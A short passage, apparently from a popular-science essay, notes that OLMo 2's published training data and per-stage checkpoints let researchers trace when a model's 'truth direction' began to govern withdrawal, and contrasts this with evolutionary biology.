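Such work is possible because OLMo 2's developers published its training data and the model's parameters after each stage of post-training. Researchers can run these earlier versions to find the stage at which the truth direction began to control withdrawal, whereas biologists can't test the frogs in which the fly detector first spread.
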